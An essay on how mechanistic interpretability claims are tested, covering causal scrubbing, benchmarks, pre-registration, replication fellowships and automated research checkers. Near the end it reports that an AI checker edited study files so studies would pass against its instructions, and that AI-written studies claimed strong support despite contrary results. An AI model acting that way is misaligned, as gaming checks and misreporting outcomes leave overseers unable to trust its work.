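*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a general test for explanations of a network. Each explanation implies that many changes to the network's activity should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all of those changes at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Take a small network that receives three numbers. A researcher thinks that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, that B does the same for the second, and that D reports whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. The test then goes like this:

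1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace A's activity with its activity on a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, A treats the two inputs alike.
3. Do the same for B and D, each time choosing an input on which the explanation gives that component the same value.
4. Replace C's activity with its activity on any input at all.
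5. Repeat for many inputs and calculate the network's average loss.

For a network that judges whether brackets balance, Redwood turned the loss into a score:

score = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after the replacements) / (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

A perfect explanation should score 100%. Redwood's researchers already had a three-part explanation of this network. The first part named the three attention heads that matter, and the other two described where those heads get their information. The first part scored 88% when combined with one of the other parts and 84% with the other, but all three together scored only 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

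The researchers also tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35% of the performance. When they revised it to allow more routes for information, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, the score rose to 86%. Some of that gain comes from making a weaker claim, because each extra route rules out some replacements. An explanation in which every part of the network mattered would score 100% without explaining anything.

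A high causal scrubbing score can also be misleading. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and its score, like a faithfulness score, can be too high when an explanation leaves out components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

Few researchers took up the method. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both *Causal Scrubbing* and the IOI paper, later suggested three reasons in a comment on the post. The method is "moderately annoying to implement", it makes explanations look bad, and Redwood had failed to persuade many people that a low score meant an explanation was wrong in an important way. Shlegeris thinks that the explanations are in fact bad, and that nobody has explained any model beyond toy ones very faithfully. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results.

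Another commenter replied that people had used the method more than this suggests. For example, it had been used to support an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and two researchers had used it to check their answers to a public interpretability challenge. In both cases, a good score was unusually likely. The commenter agreed that few people use the method partly because it often gives explanations poor scores.

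Shlegeris has a stake in the question, and the awkwardness of the method may explain more than he allows. But a general test had been available since 2022, so the lack of one can't explain much of the delay after that. His third reason, that researchers may skip a test because they don't accept its results, is also different from a shortage of tools or a fear of bad outcomes. Some of causal scrubbing's weaknesses give them grounds for doubt.

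### Known answers and unit tests

InterpBench, released in 2024, is a set of small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on them and compare the result with the known circuit, which makes the verdict easier to accept. MIB, a 2025 benchmark, combines several teams' tests in one package so that researchers can compare methods on the same tasks.

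Researchers use networks with known mechanisms, as Shi and colleagues and Geng and colleagues did. Benchmarks fit existing incentives better than causal scrubbing does, because a team with a new method can advertise a high place on a leaderboard, while a team that tests its own explanation by causal scrubbing has more to lose.

Benchmarks mainly test methods, not individual claims. Where nobody knows the right circuit, a benchmark has to rely on a score such as faithfulness, which can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

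*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for individual claims. The name comes from software, where programmers write small automatic checks for each part of a program. Suppose a researcher says that a direction in a model's activity represents a customer's anger, because strengthening it makes the model apologise. That result alone doesn't show that the direction is about anger. The four checks ask for more (the examples are invented):

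| Check | Example | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrites | Reword the complaint but keep the anger | The effect disappears |
| Matched negatives | "I'm not angry at all" | The effect is just as strong |
| Off-target damage | Ask the model an arithmetic question while changing the direction | The model's answers get worse |
| Cheap baselines | Build a direction from a list of angry words, with the same budget | The simple direction works as well |

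The proposal also includes a graph of the wanted effect against the damage at different intervention strengths, since almost any intervention will produce the wanted effect if it is strong enough. In a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2, evidence about the target behaviour alone did not reveal failures involving particular words and negation.

None of the four checks is difficult, and researchers had run versions of them before. The IOI paper, for instance, included a sentence that was expected to make no difference, and it made none. If unit tests become common, that would suggest researchers had mainly lacked a convenient checklist. Nobody seems to have applied all four to a well-known circuit yet.

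### Pass marks fixed in advance

A researcher can also decide what will count as failure before seeing any results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four pass marks for an explanation of a two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann then applied them to four more networks, trained from different random starts but with the same input and output weights.

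| What should match | Pass mark | Original network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs and the correct ones | Divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 (near miss) | Three pass, one narrowly fails |
| The network's weights and the explanation's | Largest error below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 (all fail) |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 (all fail) |
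| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | The same measurement as for patching |

Three of the first network's four seemingly strong results were guaranteed. The original plan was to write a program by hand, compile it into a network and use that as the explanation. McCann instead used the trained network itself, with labels for what each part does, so the explanation's weights were bound to match the trained network's.

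The predictions were guaranteed to be correct for a different reason. McCann had planned to make them with attribution patching, a fast approximation, but its predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects in three of five networks. McCann instead used integrated gradients, which adds up small changes between two levels of activity. Mathematically, the total must equal the effect of ablation, apart from rounding.

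McCann calls these passes trivial and treats only the output test as substantive for the first network. But that test compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, so it can show only that the network does the task almost perfectly, not how it does it.

The study shows that a fixed threshold can become ineffective when the rest of the plan changes. McCann calls a change to the training method the project's only deviation from the plan, but also reports replacing the explanation and the prediction method, and using 10 million test samples instead of 100 million. Two of these changes made tests impossible to fail.

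The failures on the other networks were more informative. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's internal activity worse than a constant average would, even though at least 98% of the SAE features in one network had a match in another by the standard measure. That match rate suggests that the networks had learned the same things. McCann found that rotating one network's activity to line it up with the other's removed nearly all of the reconstruction gap in the small networks. With the same correction, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance across nine separately trained Pythia-70m models.

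The networks appear to share many features but store them in differently rotated coordinates, and the standard measure did not detect the difference. McCann credits the fixed pass marks with making the failures "sharp instead of negotiable". Without them, a correlation of 0.6 might have counted as partial agreement.

Pre-registration needs no special equipment or permission. McCann worked alone, as did Mahale on the pre-registered multiverse analysis of the IOI task. Pre-registration still seems rare, which suggests that a lack of resources is not the main obstacle. In psychology, too, pre-registration alone seems to have had much less effect than registered reports.

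### Rules for papers and continuous review

Conferences could require authors to explain what would count against their claims. Lin and Liu propose that NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences add a disclosure rule to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports it
- list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
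- give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible contrary finding for every core assumption
- explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the IOI paper, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which the model finds the name, that patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest. A reviewer could then ask about each one.

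Authors can meet the fourth requirement by describing a result that would count against their claim without looking for it, so a paper could follow the whole rule and contain no new experiment. The rule would still help readers distinguish a test nobody thought of from one the authors knew about and didn't run. Authors could also avoid the rule by removing causal language from the paper, although readers might still interpret the claim causally.

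One objection is that the new section would become routine text. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should learn to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method. But templates also make it easier to fill in the section without thinking. The rule's effect would depend on whether reviewers have the time and knowledge to challenge what authors write.

Lan and colleagues also warn that a study that passes a checklist can gain "a false sense of rigor". They propose a public platform where researchers would develop guidelines together. People could post failed replications, partial results and criticism at any time, and each claim would link to the evidence it depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would alert everyone following a claim that relied on it.

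The platform proposed by Lan and colleagues would try to reward checking directly. Researchers could build a public portfolio of reviews and replications, much as programmers show employers their code, and get credit for correcting a small part of someone else's work. A lack of reward is a plausible reason that tests go unrun, but a portfolio would help only if employers and colleagues valued it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet, so the idea is untested.

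Some workshops already welcome negative results, including the long-running series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. Researchers can publish failed controls there, as the proposed refutations track would let them do at the main conferences. But a workshop paper usually helps a career less than a main conference paper, and nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability controls these workshops have attracted.

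### Replication groups

Second Look Research pays for checking more directly. In summer 2026 it ran a fellowship in which people replicated AI safety research, much of it about models' behaviour and some about their internals. The group says that rerunning a study on a new model costs between nothing and about $5,000, and may take a single command once a working replication exists. Producing that replication is harder, and the fellows ran into missing code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and studies with no public code at all.

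The group also says that people don't rerun old experiments because the work isn't rewarded and is unlikely to become a full publication. Its fellows sometimes spent longer writing up a replication than doing the engineering. So even if computing became free, skilled people would need time to check a result and explain what it means.

One of the fellowship's projects concerns interpretability. In 2025, Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The word's representation was stronger when the model was told to think about it. Second Look Fellowship's *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in 14 open models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

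The replication also used a stricter baseline than Lindsey's layer-by-layer results, which used zero. The fellows compared the word's representation with those of unrelated words such as "umbrella" and still found the effect. They doubt that it shows anything like a model reflecting on its own thoughts, because it appeared even in very small models and showed no clear trend with size. They favour a simpler account, which Lindsey had also described, in which the instruction marks the sentence as worth attending to. They have not traced the attention heads involved, so this remains a hypothesis.

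This replication tested new models, used a better baseline and considered a simpler explanation. That is more useful than running the same code again, which can reproduce the original mistake. Researchers can also duplicate such work without knowing it. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a forum post, describes a replication of the same experiment, and its author knew of no other.

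Second Look is small. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*, a notice from early 2026, mentions that Second Look was seeking a full-time co-founder, and its plan for rerunning studies on new models began with one part-time undergraduate. A fellowship that produces several replications in one summer is some evidence that pay and dedicated time lead to tests that normal careers don't, but it can't show how many established researchers would do the same work if paid.

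### AI agents that check research

Automated checking could reduce the need for skilled researchers' time. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a study's plan and report, runs its code, tries to reproduce its results, and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. The team tried it on 30 studies, ten written by people and 20 by AI agents. Half of the AI-written studies were meant to test claims from existing papers, and the rest to answer open questions.

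One of the AI-written studies looked for the IOI circuit. The agent kept only its proposed circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The result was −4.2%, meaning the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The original IOI circuit had reached 87%. The agent still concluded that the results "strongly" supported its hypothesis. The team suspects that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published work.

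In another study, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Both agents ran a disconfirming test, got a bad result and carried on as if it were good, a problem that making tests easier to run does not solve.

More than 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the evidence supported the claims. These figures are less bad than they sound because the checklists are long and the team counted a check as passed only if the study passed it in all three runs. Suppose a sound study faces ten checks and has a 95% chance of passing each one in each run. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of passing all ten in all three runs is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Some failures were also minor, such as repetitive code.

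Human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the reviewers had missed. A review took people 2.2 hours on average, while the system usually needed less than 30 minutes for an AI-written study and about an hour for a human-written one. The full system agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code.

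The human comparison was small. Three of the paper's authors did all the reviewing, with one person per study, and some of the 51 extra problems reflect different readings of the checklist. In early trials, the checker sometimes edited a study's files so that the study would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and access limits mostly solved the problem, but a checker biased towards passing studies is least reliable where a disconfirming test is needed.

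### Faster checks and faster claims

Newer systems can design a test themselves. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave their system claims from 16 recent papers on how AI models work. It saw neither the papers nor their code, so it had to plan and run its own experiments. That makes it less likely to repeat an error in the original code. Human experts then scored the experiments on four aspects:

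| Aspect | Score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design, including controls | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

The system scored higher than two other AI systems on every aspect. But these scores measure how well it ran the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims are true. The last score also depends partly on whether the system reached the original paper's conclusion or gave a plausible reason for disagreeing, so a correct refutation could need more explanation than a mistaken confirmation.

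Mechanist also produces its own claims, with some controls. In one project it steered a model that writes DNA sequences towards proteins with more alpha helices (spiral-shaped sections). The predicted share of helix rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature gave 43.2%. An automated system can include this control every time, even when a researcher in a hurry might have skipped it.

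For other claims, someone has to think of the right control. The system identified "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small language model. Switching off one head cut the model's accuracy at reporting what a person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while switching off random heads had little effect. But the prompt states the person's belief, so switching off a head that copies a name from the prompt might give the same result, and the comparison with random heads can't rule that out. A better control would use a prompt that mentions the name without saying that anyone believes anything about it.

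The system could also accept a false claim by chance because it makes repeated attempts. If a result is unreliable, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the conclusion holds up or its budget runs out. As in a drug trial with many outcomes, the chance of a false success grows with the number of tries. A false claim with a 5% chance of surviving each attempt would survive at least one of ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. The system's checks on other datasets and models should lower the chance for each attempt, but readers would need a full record of the attempts to account for their number.

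Whether automation reduces the backlog of untested claims depends on what people use it for. Suppose researchers publish 20 claims a month and somebody tests five of them. If AI makes both activities ten times as fast, there will be 200 claims and 50 tests a month, so the backlog will grow by 150 claims a month instead of 15. Mechanist's developers had it generate 140 hypotheses in each of four research areas to measure how diverse its ideas were. They attempted to reproduce 16 existing claims.
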